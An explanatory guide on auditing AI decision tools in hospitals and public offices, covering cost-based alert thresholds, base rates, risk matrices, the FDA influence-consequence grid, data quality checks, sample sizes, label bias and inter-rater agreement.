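Many flagging tools estimate the probability that a case is real and raise an alert when it exceeds a threshold. The right threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that the case is real, C_M the cost of a miss and C_FA the cost of a false alarm. If the tool raises an alert, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_M. An alert is the cheaper choice when

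p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_FA,

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M).

If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a case is a probability of 1/51, or about 2%. On average, one of every 51 cases with exactly that probability is real, so flagging all 51 prevents one miss and causes 50 false alarms, which together cost as much as the miss.

The costs of a miss and a false alarm must both be measured relative to a correct decision. Suppose a missed case does 100 units of harm, while a case that staff catch in time still does 40, because treatment has risks and doesn't always work. The cost of a miss is then 60 units. If a false alarm costs 2 units, the alert threshold is 2/(2 + 60), or 3.2%. A team that uses the full 100 units for a miss gets a threshold of 2.0% and sends alerts that aren't worth sending.

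The probabilities also have to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 2% of the cases the tool puts at 2% turn out to be real. If the tool overstates every probability threefold, only one in 150 of those cases is real, and each prevented miss comes with about 150 false alarms instead of about 50. Some tools show only "high", "medium" or "low", and the formula can't be used with them until somebody has measured what share of each group is real.

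### How many alerts would be real

The threshold determines when the tool raises an alert, but staff will also want to know how often the alerts are right. That depends on the base rate and on two properties of the tool. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of all other cases that it correctly leaves alone. For 1,000 cases, with a base rate of 2%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the numbers are:

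| | Real | Not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The tool catches 16 of the 20 real cases and raises false alarms on 98 of the 980 others, so only about 14% of its alerts are real. Most alerts are false because real cases are so rare. This is compatible with a threshold of 2%, because 14% is the average probability across all alerts, while the threshold is the lowest probability at which an alert is worth sending.

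A provider can describe the same tool in more flattering terms. It is right in 898 of 1,000 cases, an accuracy of about 90%, but a tool that never raised an alert would be right in 980. If the provider tested it on data in which half the cases were real, 400 of every 450 alerts would have been correct, or 89%. At a site with a base rate of 0.2%, fewer than 2% of alerts would be correct. Auditors should therefore ask for sensitivity and specificity, and redo the table with their own base rate. Even these two figures may not hold at a site with milder cases, which are harder to detect.

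### Where the formula breaks down

The formula needs a single figure for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and the people affected may not agree on one. A manager short of nurses might say 10 times, which gives a threshold of 9.1%, while the family of a patient who died after a missed alarm might say 200 times, which gives 0.5%. More data won't settle a disagreement about values, so somebody accountable for the service has to choose the figure, and the choice should not be left to the provider's engineers by default.

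It helps to use the formula in reverse, to find the ratio that a tool's threshold implies. A threshold of t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm, so a tool supplied with a 20% threshold has an implied ratio of only 4. A senior nurse may see at once that 4 is far too low, even if she would hesitate to defend a ratio of 50.

The formula also treats each case separately, which assumes that staff have time for every alert. If a false alarm takes ten minutes to check, the 98 in the table take more than 16 hours. On a ward with time for only 60 of the 114 alerts, the real threshold is the point where the nurses run out of time. Each false alarm then takes up ten minutes and also delays care for a patient further down the list. A threshold that suits a well-staffed afternoon may be too low at three in the morning. On such a ward, it is better to start with the number of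 alerts staff can answer and estimate how many real cases the top 60 would contain.

The formula also leaves out alarm fatigue. Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold, which raises sensitivity to 95% and reduces specificity to 80%. The tool now catches 19 of the 20 real cases and raises 196 false alarms. If a missed case counts as 50 and a false alarm as 1, the total cost falls from 4 × 50 + 98 = 298 to 1 × 50 + 196 = 246. But if staff responded to 90% of alerts before the change and respond to 65% after it, they help about 12 of the 20 patients instead of 14. These response rates are invented, but a hospital could get real ones from the logs of alerts it already uses.

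### The UK toolkit's scores

Most project teams can't put a probability and a cost on every risk, so they score them instead. Under the *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, the team gives each risk a likelihood and an impact between 1 and 5 and multiplies the two. It can then weight the result by how much that type of risk matters to the organisation. The likelihood bands, with some of the toolkit's examples of impact, are:

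| Score | Likelihood | Loss to the organisation | Cost to citizens | Delay in access to the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under £10,000 | Under £1,000 | Under 1 hour |
| 2 | 5–20% | £10,000–£50,000 | £1,000–£5,000 | 1–4 hours |
| 3 | 20–50% | £50,000–£200,000 | £5,000–£20,000 | 4–8 hours |
| 4 | 50–80% | £200,000–£1 million | £20,000–£100,000 | 8–24 hours |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over £1 million | Over £100,000 | Over 24 hours |

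A hospital or a benefits office would have to adapt the impact scale before using it. The toolkit's questions for teams cover physical and mental well-being, but the scale doesn't cover injury or death. A £900 cost to citizens counts as negligible, though a family on benefits may need that much for rent, and it is unclear whether the figure is per person or in total. Yet a 25-hour delay counts as catastrophic for any service.

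The likelihood bands have no unit or period. A tool that errs in 1% of cases scores 1 if the team considers a single case, but 5 if the team considers a year with 10,000 cases, because at least one error is then practically certain. The team should write "per case" or "per year" next to the scale before scoring.

If a risk could have several outcomes, the team can use the toolkit to combine them into one weighted impact score or take the highest score. The highest is the better choice for a safety-critical decision. With equal weights, one outcome scored 5 and two scored 1 average 2.3, which is close to "minor".

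Multiplying the scores can mislead here, as it can in FMEA, because a rare catastrophe (1 × 5) ties with a near-certain but trivial loss (5 × 1). For example, a 4% chance of losing £10 million and a 90% chance of losing £5,000 both score 5, although the expected losses are £400,000 and £4,500. Multiplying can also put risks in the wrong order. A 30% chance of losing £100,000 has an expected loss of only £30,000 but scores 9 (3 × 3), so a team working down its list would deal with it before the £10 million risk. And since the lowest band includes everything under 5%, a 1 in 25 chance of a death scores the same as a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

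### The argument over risk matrices

A grid that combines likelihood and impact in this way is called a risk matrix, and its faults are not unique to the UK toolkit. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed such grids mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. If the frequent hazards are mild and the rare ones severe, the ranking can be worse than random. That pattern is common in the work this audit covers, where staff deal with minor problems every day and a disaster once in several years. Cox also found that two people can give opposite ratings to the same risk.

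Part of the problem is that the scores are ordinal, so they rank risks without measuring how far apart they are. On the toolkit's scale, an impact of 5 counts five times as much as an impact of 1, but the financial loss is at least a hundred times as large. People also make errors when they assign the scores. JPT's *Risk management*, an article in a petroleum engineering journal, describes a review of 30 papers that used matrices as best practice. Among the known defects it lists is centring bias, the habit of avoiding both ends of a scale, which means that a team will rarely give anything a 5.

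Defenders reply that matrices are quick and that a group can use them together. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes on risk management, values them for producing timely results in a workshop and presenting complex risks concisely, though he grants that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which is hostile to matrices, attributes their popularity to their simplicity, their traffic-light colours and their usability with little or no data. Initial audits usually have little data. A nurse, a lawyer and an engineer can each score twenty risks in an hour, and if the nurse gives a 5 where the engineer gives a 2, the group can discuss why.

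Cox complained in 2008 that little research had tested whether risk matrices lead to better decisions, and the evidence is still thin. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments in which 2,699 participants answered questions about invented flood risks. The matrices were not always better than a short text. Participants understood a matrix better when its labels rose as steeply as the quantities behind them (1, 5, 25, 125, 625 instead of 1 to 5). The experiments tested how well people read a finished matrix, so they provide no evidence about how well a team fills one in.

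A matrix is useful for running the first workshop but a poor basis for ranking the risks identified there. A department that has to use the toolkit can make three changes. First, it can divide the lowest likelihood band, as the UK's National Risk Register does. Sutherland and colleagues give the register's lower bands as under 0.2%, 0.2–1% and 1–5%. Second, it can use scores that rise more steeply on both axes, so that a rare catastrophe scores the same as a frequent minor problem only if it is about as many times worse as it is less likely. Third, it can look separately at every risk with the highest impact, as auditors should with the severe entries in an FMEA. The final decision has to weigh the stakes against the state of the data and the available expertise.

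### Influence and consequence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a grid for rating a model's risk without estimating how often the model will fail. The grid is in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It combines model influence, which is the weight of the AI's output relative to the other evidence for a decision, with decision consequence, which is the significance of the harm if the decision is wrong. Companies should rate consequence without regard to how they use the model, so adding a human reviewer may lower the influence rating but not the consequence rating.

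The draft gives two hypothetical examples. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants and send them home. The model's influence is high because nothing else would inform that choice, and the consequence of an error is high because the reaction is life-threatening, so the model risk is high. Drug B comes in vials, and an AI system checks the fill level of each one from images. The consequence is high because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from every batch, so FDA rates the influence as low and the model risk as medium.

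The second rating understates the AI's influence for some errors. Measuring a sample is a good way to catch a fault that affects the whole batch, but it usually misses isolated ones. If only one vial in 1,000 is underfilled and the manufacturer measures 20, the chance that the sample contains the bad one is about 2%. The AI is almost the only check for isolated faults, so its influence on them is high. Rating influence separately for each kind of error would be safer.

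A deployer can use this method before it has any performance data, because its workflow map is enough to rate both factors. In the hospital's plan, the function that mutes oxygen alarms rates high on both. A nurse's confirmation can reduce the influence of the suggested alarm limits, but if she confirms thirty in a row without opening the patients' records, she adds no evidence of her own, and their influence is high too. The hospital can use these ratings to decide how much proof to require. FDA wants stricter performance criteria and more detail for high-risk models, but the grid doesn't specify when a risk is unacceptable.

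FDA does not appear to have finalised the draft by early December 2026. It still marked the draft "Not for implementation" in June, and the drug centre's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, also called it a draft. In July, Eglovitch (2026) reported in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that the centre was planning new guidance on assuring AI-based software in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations, but she did not mention a final version of the 2025 draft.

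In August 2026 FDA suggested a similar grid for medical devices that use generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) describes one axis as what the software does, from providing information to acting autonomously, and the other as the consequence of relying on a wrong output. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that FDA's discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance and asks the public 26 questions. A product's function is easier to establish than its influence, but it can be a poor substitute, since an unchecked summary may have more influence than a recommended dose that a pharmacist checks.

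### Comparing with present practice

To judge an AI tool's error rate, auditors need to know how well staff do without it. A tool that misses 4 of every 20 real cases would improve a ward where staff now miss 6, but endanger patients on a ward where they miss 1. Many deployers don't know their staff's error rate. Caetano and colleagues cite ample evidence that human decisions are often biased and noisy (inconsistent without good reason), and warn that an organisation that doesn't measure its staff's decisions may be "in the dark" about their quality.

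Suppose that in the 1,000 cases above, nurses working without the tool catch 14 of the 20 real cases and raise 30 false alarms. With a miss at 50 times the cost of a false alarm, present practice costs 6 × 50 + 30 = 330 and the tool costs 298. A sales presentation might compare the tool with catching nobody, which costs 1,000, and announce a saving of 702. The saving over the nurses is 32. If a miss is only 20 times as bad, the nurses cost 150 and the tool 178, so the hospital would be better off without it. The two are equal at a ratio of 34. The manager and the bereaved family therefore don't have to agree on an exact figure, only on whether it is above 34. (The sum treats the tool as a replacement for the nurses' judgement; how the two perform together is a separate question.)

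Auditors can measure present practice by having domain experts judge a sample of past cases without knowing what staff decided. The tool and the staff have to be judged on the same kind of cases against the same reference answers, or the comparison is worthless. Samples are often too small. If staff missed 6 of 20 real cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 12% to 54%. Auditors can find more real cases by searching the records for patients who had an emergency and checking whether anyone responded to the earlier signs. However, this finds only the misses that were discovered, so it can make present practice look better than it is.

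Totals can also hide a change in who is harmed. Six misses spread across a ward may be easier to defend than four that all affect patients with poor circulation, who were safer before the tool was introduced. Auditors should also compare the tool with the easiest improvement that needs no AI. On the alarm project, that might mean spending an afternoon correcting alarm limits that nobody has reviewed for years.

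People who want the project have a motive to choose favourable figures. Caetano and colleagues found in discussions with risk and compliance practitioners that many organisations have tacit incentives to under-report risk, and they also consider the measurement of AI risk immature. A sensible precaution is to have someone outside the project set low, middle and high values for each estimate and check whether the answer changes. In the example, a difference of one missed case can change it. If the nurses miss 5 cases instead of 6, the ratio at which the tool breaks even rises from 34 to 68, and a hospital that considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm should keep its present practice.

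## Checking that the data exist and are good enough

If one missed case can reverse a hospital's decision about a tool, the hospital needs more cases and needs to know that its records of them are right. The auditors should write down what the records have to prove before they open any. Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 people who work with AI systems or supply data for them, and found that the interviewees judged data by whether the data supported a specific claim. An example of such a claim is "This archive can show whether the tool misses fewer than 1% of real falls in oxygen." An archive that can't support that claim may still be good enough for planning staff rotas.

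### Three bodies of data

Every AI system has the data it was built on, the data it was tested on, and the data it will receive in use. Test results indicate how well it will perform on the ward only if the test data resemble the data in use. Suppose a provider built the alarm tool on five years of records from two American university hospitals and tested it on the sixth year from the same two. Even if the result is excellent and honestly reported, it doesn't show how the tool will perform for a buyer such as a district hospital whose older monitors send a reading every five seconds instead of every second.

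Auditors can find such gaps by comparing where the three bodies of data come from, which years and patients they cover, what equipment produced them and how often values arrive. A difference doesn't rule the tool out, but it gives the auditors something specific to test. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* lists discrepancies between training and test data among the known safety problems of AI in health care, along with purchases in which nobody established whether the algorithm was valid for the site that would use it.

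The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) divides the data more finely, into six groups, and includes the outputs that go to users. Outputs belong there because they are often used later as inputs. If nurses paste the tool's summary of the night's alarms into patients' records, next year's training data will lack whatever the summary left out.

### Bought-in models and the documents they retrieve

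Suppose a housing office wants a general-purpose language model to sort repair reports and answer tenants' questions. The office can't inspect the text the provider trained the model on, and the provider may disclose little about it. The audit therefore concentrates on the test data, the inputs the system will receive in use, and whatever the provider does disclose.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Reliability and safety*, a page of guidance for Australian agencies, suggests asking the provider how it evaluated the model and on which data, how it handles new versions, and where it would store the agency's data. The page also warns that a model trained on US-centric data may be unreliable on Australian subjects. The housing office can check for a similar weakness itself. A British tenant who writes "the immersion's gone" has no hot water, and with fifty real reports the office can find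 out in an afternoon whether the model interprets such phrases correctly. Because old reports are unpublished, they are unlikely to be in the model's training data, whereas the questions in a public benchmark may well be. The results apply only to the version tested, so the contract should require the provider to announce changes early enough for the office to repeat the test.

Many such systems also search the deployer's own documents and add the passages they find to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Those documents are then part of the data the system uses, so auditors should find out who owns each one, when it was last revised, and whether the system can retrieve files that the person asking has no right to see. If the 2019 and 2026 versions of the repairs policy are in the same folder, the model may quote either.

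The office should measure the search separately from the model. Staff can write 100 typical questions and mark the passage that answers each. If the search finds the right passage for 90 questions and the model answers 95% of those correctly, tenants get about 86 right answers. A better model could add four or five more. The office can get the other ten only by improving the search or tidying its documents.

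An AI agent may also keep notes and rely on them later. One person interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues described a coding agent that responded strangely after its memory became corrupted, until the team cleared the memory and reloaded the code. The interviewees who worked with agents said nobody in their organisations was responsible for this kind of data. Only three of the sixteen interviewees discussed it in depth, so the interviews are an early warning but don't show how often such problems happen. An auditor can still ask who may write to an agent's memory, how long entries last and who can delete them.

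### Whether the data are available

A value in the archive may not have been entered yet when a decision was made. Suppose a nurse changes a patient's breathing support at 03:10 and enters the change at 04:00, recording its time as 03:10. Anyone who studies the archive will conclude that the value was available at 03:15, but a tool running live would not have received it by then. Auditors need both the time of the event and the time of entry. If the database stores only one, they can stand beside a nurse and measure the delay for ten entries.

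The deployer also needs the right to use the data for this purpose. A hospital that lawfully holds records for treating patients may not be free to give them to a company that wants to train a model. The Digital Transformation Agency requires Australian agencies to check that the proposed use stays within the limits of the original consent, and the EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Deletion is particularly difficult once a model has been trained on the data. One of Gopinath and colleagues' interviewees gave the example of a straight line fitted to data points. If the developer removes a person's point at their request, the line can still predict the deleted value. An office can delete a personal record from a searchable folder when the law requires it, but if it has trained a model on the records, it may also have to retrain the model. It should therefore decide how to handle deletion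 requests before training starts.

The best way to check whether a team can extract the data is to ask for a sample. Auditors might request 200 records from different months, by day and by night, in the form the system needs, and note how long the extraction takes. They may learn that the export leaves out cancelled entries, that the vendor of the record system charges for each query, or that important facts are in free text. They may also find codes that nobody can explain. The *Data quality checklist* (2026), a short guide from the Australian government, gives "status 04" as an example of a value that needs a definition.

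### How many real cases are enough

Rare emergencies matter most in testing a safety-critical function, and they are the hardest cases to collect. If a tool catches every one of *n* real cases, the 3/*n* bound for faultless trials applies to its miss rate too. The bound follows from a short calculation. For a true miss rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no miss in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

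(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons use it when reading reports of operations without complications, for samples of more than 30. A surgeon whose last 60 operations had no complications can rule out only complication rates above 5%.

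To show that a tool misses at most 1% of real cases, a team needs to test it on about 300 real cases and find that it catches them all. Cases in which nothing was wrong don't count. At a base rate of 2%, the team would have to go through about 15,000 records to find 300 real cases, and it has to identify them without the tool's help. At three minutes a record, that takes 750 hours of expert time. Searching for known emergencies is quicker, but it tends to find the obvious ones, which the tool is least likely to miss.

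The sample size *n* has to be the number of independent cases. The twelve-bed unit, with about 190 actionable alarms per patient a day, produces 300 such alarms in just over three hours. But they come from only twelve patients, and a tool that handles one alarm from a patient correctly will probably handle the next one correctly too, so the effective sample size is closer to twelve than to 300.

A good overall result may also hide a weak one for a small group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule applies to subgroups too. If only 30 of the 300 real cases come from patients with poor circulation, the miss rate in that group could still be as high as about 10%, even if none of the 30 is missed.

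Most tools will miss something, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule loses its simplicity once that happens. After one miss the 95% upper bound is about 4.7/*n*, and after two it is about 6.3/*n*. A team that finds one miss in 300 cases has therefore shown only that the miss rate is below about 1.6%. If it wants to estimate the rate instead of bounding it, it can use a formula given in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026):

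*n* ≥ (*z*/*d*)² × *p*

Here *p* is the expected miss rate, *d* is the margin of error the team will accept, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Measuring a miss rate of about 5% to within two percentage points requires (1.96/0.02)² × 0.05, or 480, real cases. At a base rate of 2%, the team needs 24,000 records to get that many. The formula assumes that the team chooses its cases at random, so the team can learn little about night shifts from 480 day-shift cases.

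A provider short of real cases may offer synthetic ones. An interviewee in Gopinath and colleagues' study warned that synthetic examples made from a few real samples cluster around those samples and cover the boundary between classes poorly. Another used synthetic scenarios to cover events too rare to observe, which is reasonable for training a system or looking for weaknesses. But 20 real cases and 280 variations on them are not 300 independent cases, and a deployer that needs 300 would do better to pool records with similar sites.

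### Measuring quality

People who work with data usually divide quality into dimensions. Five of them matter for almost every plan, and auditors can measure each one on a sample of a few hundred records:

| Dimension | Meaning | A measurement for the alarm tool |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The records and fields the system needs are there | Share of minutes with an oxygen reading, by ward, shift and patient group |
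| Accuracy | The values match reality | Share of readings within an agreed distance of a blood test taken at the same time |
| Timeliness | Values arrive soon enough and are still current | Delay between measurement and arrival, for the typical reading and for the slowest 5% |
| Consistency | The same fact has the same value, unit and code everywhere | Share of patients whose weight is the same in the ward and pharmacy systems |
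| Representativeness | The data cover the people and situations the system will meet | Share of each patient group in the data, compared with last year's admissions |

The *Data quality checklist* adds uniqueness, because a system that counts the same event twice will give it too much influence. Some of its accuracy checks are easy to automate, such as looking for ages no human has reached or Australian postcodes that don't have four digits. These checks find impossible values but not plausible ones that are wrong. A default weight of 70 kg passes every range check, even for a patient who weighs 45 kg. A chart of all the recorded weights would reveal the default, because far too many patients would be listed at exactly 70 kg.

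The checklist's best advice is to ask whether values are missing at random or in a pattern. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients have no usable oxygen readings, so the data are 97% complete. If 27 of those 30 are among the 100 patients with poor circulation, readings are missing for 27% of that group but only 0.3% of the other patients.

Sometimes the most dangerous cases are missing from the data. A manager of vehicle data told Gopinath and colleagues about a collection of 10,000 crashes that seemed comprehensive. The most violent crashes destroy the recording equipment, so the collection lacked the worst 10%, which accounted for 95% of the fatal accidents. More data from the same recorders would not have helped. A similar gap occurs when a finger clip falls off a patient who is having a seizure. Auditors can look for such gaps by asking how each record is made and what could prevent that.

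The ISO/IEC 5259 series, on data quality for analytics and machine learning, adds a management process to such measurements. Part 1 explains the common concepts and how the parts fit together, and Part 2 covers the measures. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 5259.3:2024* (2024), identical to the international Part 3, sets requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving data quality. If a provider follows Part 3, the deployer has reason to believe that someone there looks for bad data and corrects it. The deployer still has to decide how complete or timely the data must be for its own use, and it should set those limits before it sees the results. For example, readings can arrive an hour late and still be useful for counting alarms per shift, but a ten-second delay is too long for the muting function.

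Australia's technical standard has 27 criteria on data. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's list, nine are required, including defining quality criteria, validating data, measuring representativeness and managing bias. The standard only recommends tracing data to its source, profiling it for errors and managing the quality of labels. For a safety-critical decision, a deployer should treat these as required too, because an agency could meet all nine required criteria without asking two people to label the same case.

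### Leakage, drift and the traces of past decisions

Good data can still produce a misleading test. Leakage occurs when a system receives information in training or testing that it won't have in use. The late entry for breathing support is one source of leakage, because a test on the archive would give the tool a value that didn't reach the database until 50 minutes later. The error is worse if the nurse made the change in response to the alarm, because the tool would then use a record of the action to "predict" that the alarm needed action.

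Leakage can also occur when the same patient appears in both the training and test data, since the tool may have learned patterns specific to that patient. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 19* requires agencies to keep training data separate from the data used for validation and testing, but separate files can still contain alarms from the same bed on the same night. Dividing the records by patient and date is safer, for example by training on patients admitted up to 2024 and testing on new patients from 2025. Auditors should be suspicious of a tool that beats experienced staff by a wide margin or depends heavily on one input. They can ask the provider to repeat the test with that input withheld or delayed by an hour.

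Drift is a change over time that makes past data a poorer guide. The agency's guidance distinguishes data drift from concept drift. Data drift is a change in the inputs, as when the hospital buys a new type of finger clip that reads slightly lower. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the inputs and what the system predicts. If doctors adopt a lower oxygen target for some patients, a reading that used to require action no longer does. Auditors can look for drift in the archive before launch, although deployers usually think of it as something to monitor afterwards. They plot the average of each input, the share of missing values and the base rate month by month, then ask staff about every jump. If there were three unexplained jumps in two years, another will probably occur soon after launch.

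None of these checks will detect how past decisions distort the records. The housing office can inspect only 45 of its 60 urgent reports a day, so it learns about gas leaks only at the addresses its inspectors visit. If it tends to skip vaguely worded reports and the archive counts skipped reports as "no leak", a system trained on the archive will treat vague reports as safe and rank them lower, and the office will then inspect even fewer of them. On a hospital ward, a nurse who acts early on warning signs may prevent a patient from deteriorating, so those signs look harmless in the record.

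Auditors should count such outcomes as unknown. To learn about them, the office could send inspectors to three randomly chosen low-ranked reports a day. If none of the 300 inspections made over 100 days found a leak, the office could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of low-ranked reports involve one.

### When the reference answer measures something else

The Australian standard uses a borrowed definition of ground truth, under which the term "does not imply" that a label corresponds to the real world. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documents what can happen when it doesn't, using the case of a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million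 people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the extra care, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

The programme was for patients with complex health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Cost is easy to find in insurance claims, and sicker people tend to cost more to treat. The algorithm didn't use race as an input, and it predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care in the following year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who compared the algorithm's predictions only with actual costs would have found little wrong with it.

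The team then compared the scores with the patients' health, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Spending explained the difference, because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. The team points to barriers to care, and to bias and mistrust between patients and doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated Black patients' need.

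To gauge the effect, the researchers simulated a programme that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's most quoted result, but the simulation relied on the patients' actual conditions, which would not be available to a tool in advance. A more realistic comparison comes from new models that the team trained on the same data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The model that predicted chronic conditions was somewhat worse at identifying high-cost patients, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%.

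Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of the racial disparity. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if patients in each score band had been picked at random, at the rate doctors enrolled patients from that band.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* applies the lesson by having auditors check whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. To do this, auditors can write down what the deployer cares about and what the data record, then list the people for whom the two differ. For example, an employer that uses staying two years as a measure of job performance will underrate good employees who left because their partners had to move. Similarly, if a housing office assumes a repair was made whenever a tenant doesn't complain again, it will overlook tenants who gave up.

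They should then compare the system's scores with a second measure, as Obermeyer's team did with chronic conditions. This may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* revisits the same problem with a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients and reports that its method could identify the less biased of the available targets. But such a method can choose only among measures already recorded.

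### Whether experts agree on the answer

For many functions no record comes close to the right answer, and the team has to ask experts to judge each case. That works only if the experts would give similar answers independently. Suppose two senior nurses look at the same 200 alarms and decide, without conferring, which ones needed action:

| | Nurse B: action | Nurse B: no action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
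| Nurse A: action | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Nurse A: no action | 20 | 130 | 150 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

They agree on 160 alarms, or 80%, but some of that agreement is luck. Each nurse chose "action" for a quarter of the alarms. If both had done so at random, they would have agreed on 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this chance level, as a share of the most it could:

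κ = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. By a common rule of thumb, 0.47 is "moderate" agreement, which is generous here. Of the 70 alarms that at least one nurse wanted action on, both nurses wanted action on only 30. A tool that copied nurse A perfectly would miss 20 of the 50 alarms that nurse B thought mattered. If a provider claimed a sensitivity of 95% for this task, the figure would be hard to interpret.

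Raw agreement is even more misleading for rare events. If two experts each flag 20 of 1,000 cases and have only 10 in common, they agree on 98% of the cases, but kappa is 0.49. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests that several people label the same data independently so that an agency can analyse the correlation between their labels. Correlation can also miss disagreement. If one nurse always rates urgency a point higher than another, their ratings correlate perfectly but never match.

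If kappa is low, the nurses should discuss the 40 alarms they disagreed on. One nurse may have taken "needed action" to mean within a minute and the other within the hour. Once they have a clearer definition, they can judge a new set of alarms. If they still disagree, the question probably has no stable reference answer, and the team needs either a different question or an outcome it can observe later.

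A high kappa isn't enough either, because experts can make the same mistake. Two clerks would agree almost perfectly on what a patient's care had cost, but that cost may be a poor measure of how much care the patient needed.

Labels increasingly come from another model or are checked by one. An engineer in the car industry told Gopinath and colleagues that his team trains a first model on its labelled data, runs it over everything, and re-examines the sequences where the model and the label differ most. The team can find errors this way on a scale no human review could match. But the model learned from the same labels, so this check won't reveal a mistake that runs through all of them. If a provider's reference answers come from a model, auditors should ask for the kappa between that model and human experts on a random sample.

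### How data problems surface

Teams often discover these problems late. In 2020, Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa for *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021). All worked on high-stakes uses such as cancer diagnosis, loans and road safety. The paper introduced the term "data cascade" for a chain of events in which an early data problem causes growing harm later. Of the practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one cascade and 45.3% had experienced two or more.

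The most common kind of cascade, which 54.7% reported, began when a system trained on tidy data was used in the physical world. Wind or rain shifted a traffic camera slightly, and the system failed to detect violations. A model could mistake a drop of oil on a medical image for cancer. Such cascades took up to two or three years to appear, almost always after launch. Practitioners had few ways to notice them earlier, because they tracked the accuracy of the whole system and had no comparable measure for the data. The paper's title quotes one practitioner and refers to incentives, since people get publications and jobs for better models but not for cleaning data.

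The 92% figure describes only the people in the sample, some of whom the researchers found through their own networks, so it shouldn't be read as an estimate for AI projects in general. Many of them also worked where digital records were scarce, and 74% had to collect data from scratch. A hospital with electronic records might have fewer problems with its data.

In the 2026 interviews, Gopinath and colleagues spoke to people at nine organisations, mostly in the car industry. These organisations had mature data practices, but the interviewees too described defects that passed through several stages before anybody noticed. Each team could vouch for its own stage, but nobody was responsible for the whole chain. Newer systems have also made causes harder to trace. When one model turns camera images directly into steering, an engineer who sees the car turn the wrong way can't easily tell whether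 the image, the training data or the model was at fault. The study included only 16 interviews, so it can't show whether such failures have become more or less common since 2020. For each input, a deployer can at least name one person who is responsible for it from the sensor to the screen.

### A silent trial

A deployer can make some of these discoveries earlier by running a silent trial, in which the system runs on live data but nobody acts on its outputs. This differs from a pilot, in which some staff use the system in their work. In a silent trial, the alarm tool would receive real readings from the unit and compute its rankings and mutes, but the monitors would sound as usual and the nurses would not see the tool's outputs.

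The team first freezes the system's version and writes down what it will measure. It then logs every input as it arrives, along with every output and gap, and records the time of each. Experts establish the reference answers without seeing the outputs, since a nurse who knows that the tool dismissed an alarm may judge the alarm differently. The team can then compare the live results with those from the archive. If the tool caught 80% of real cases in the archive but only 60% in the trial, the team might find in the logs that a blood result arrived too late to use for a quarter of the cases the tool should have caught. The team would also know the unit's true base rate and how many alerts each shift would have received.

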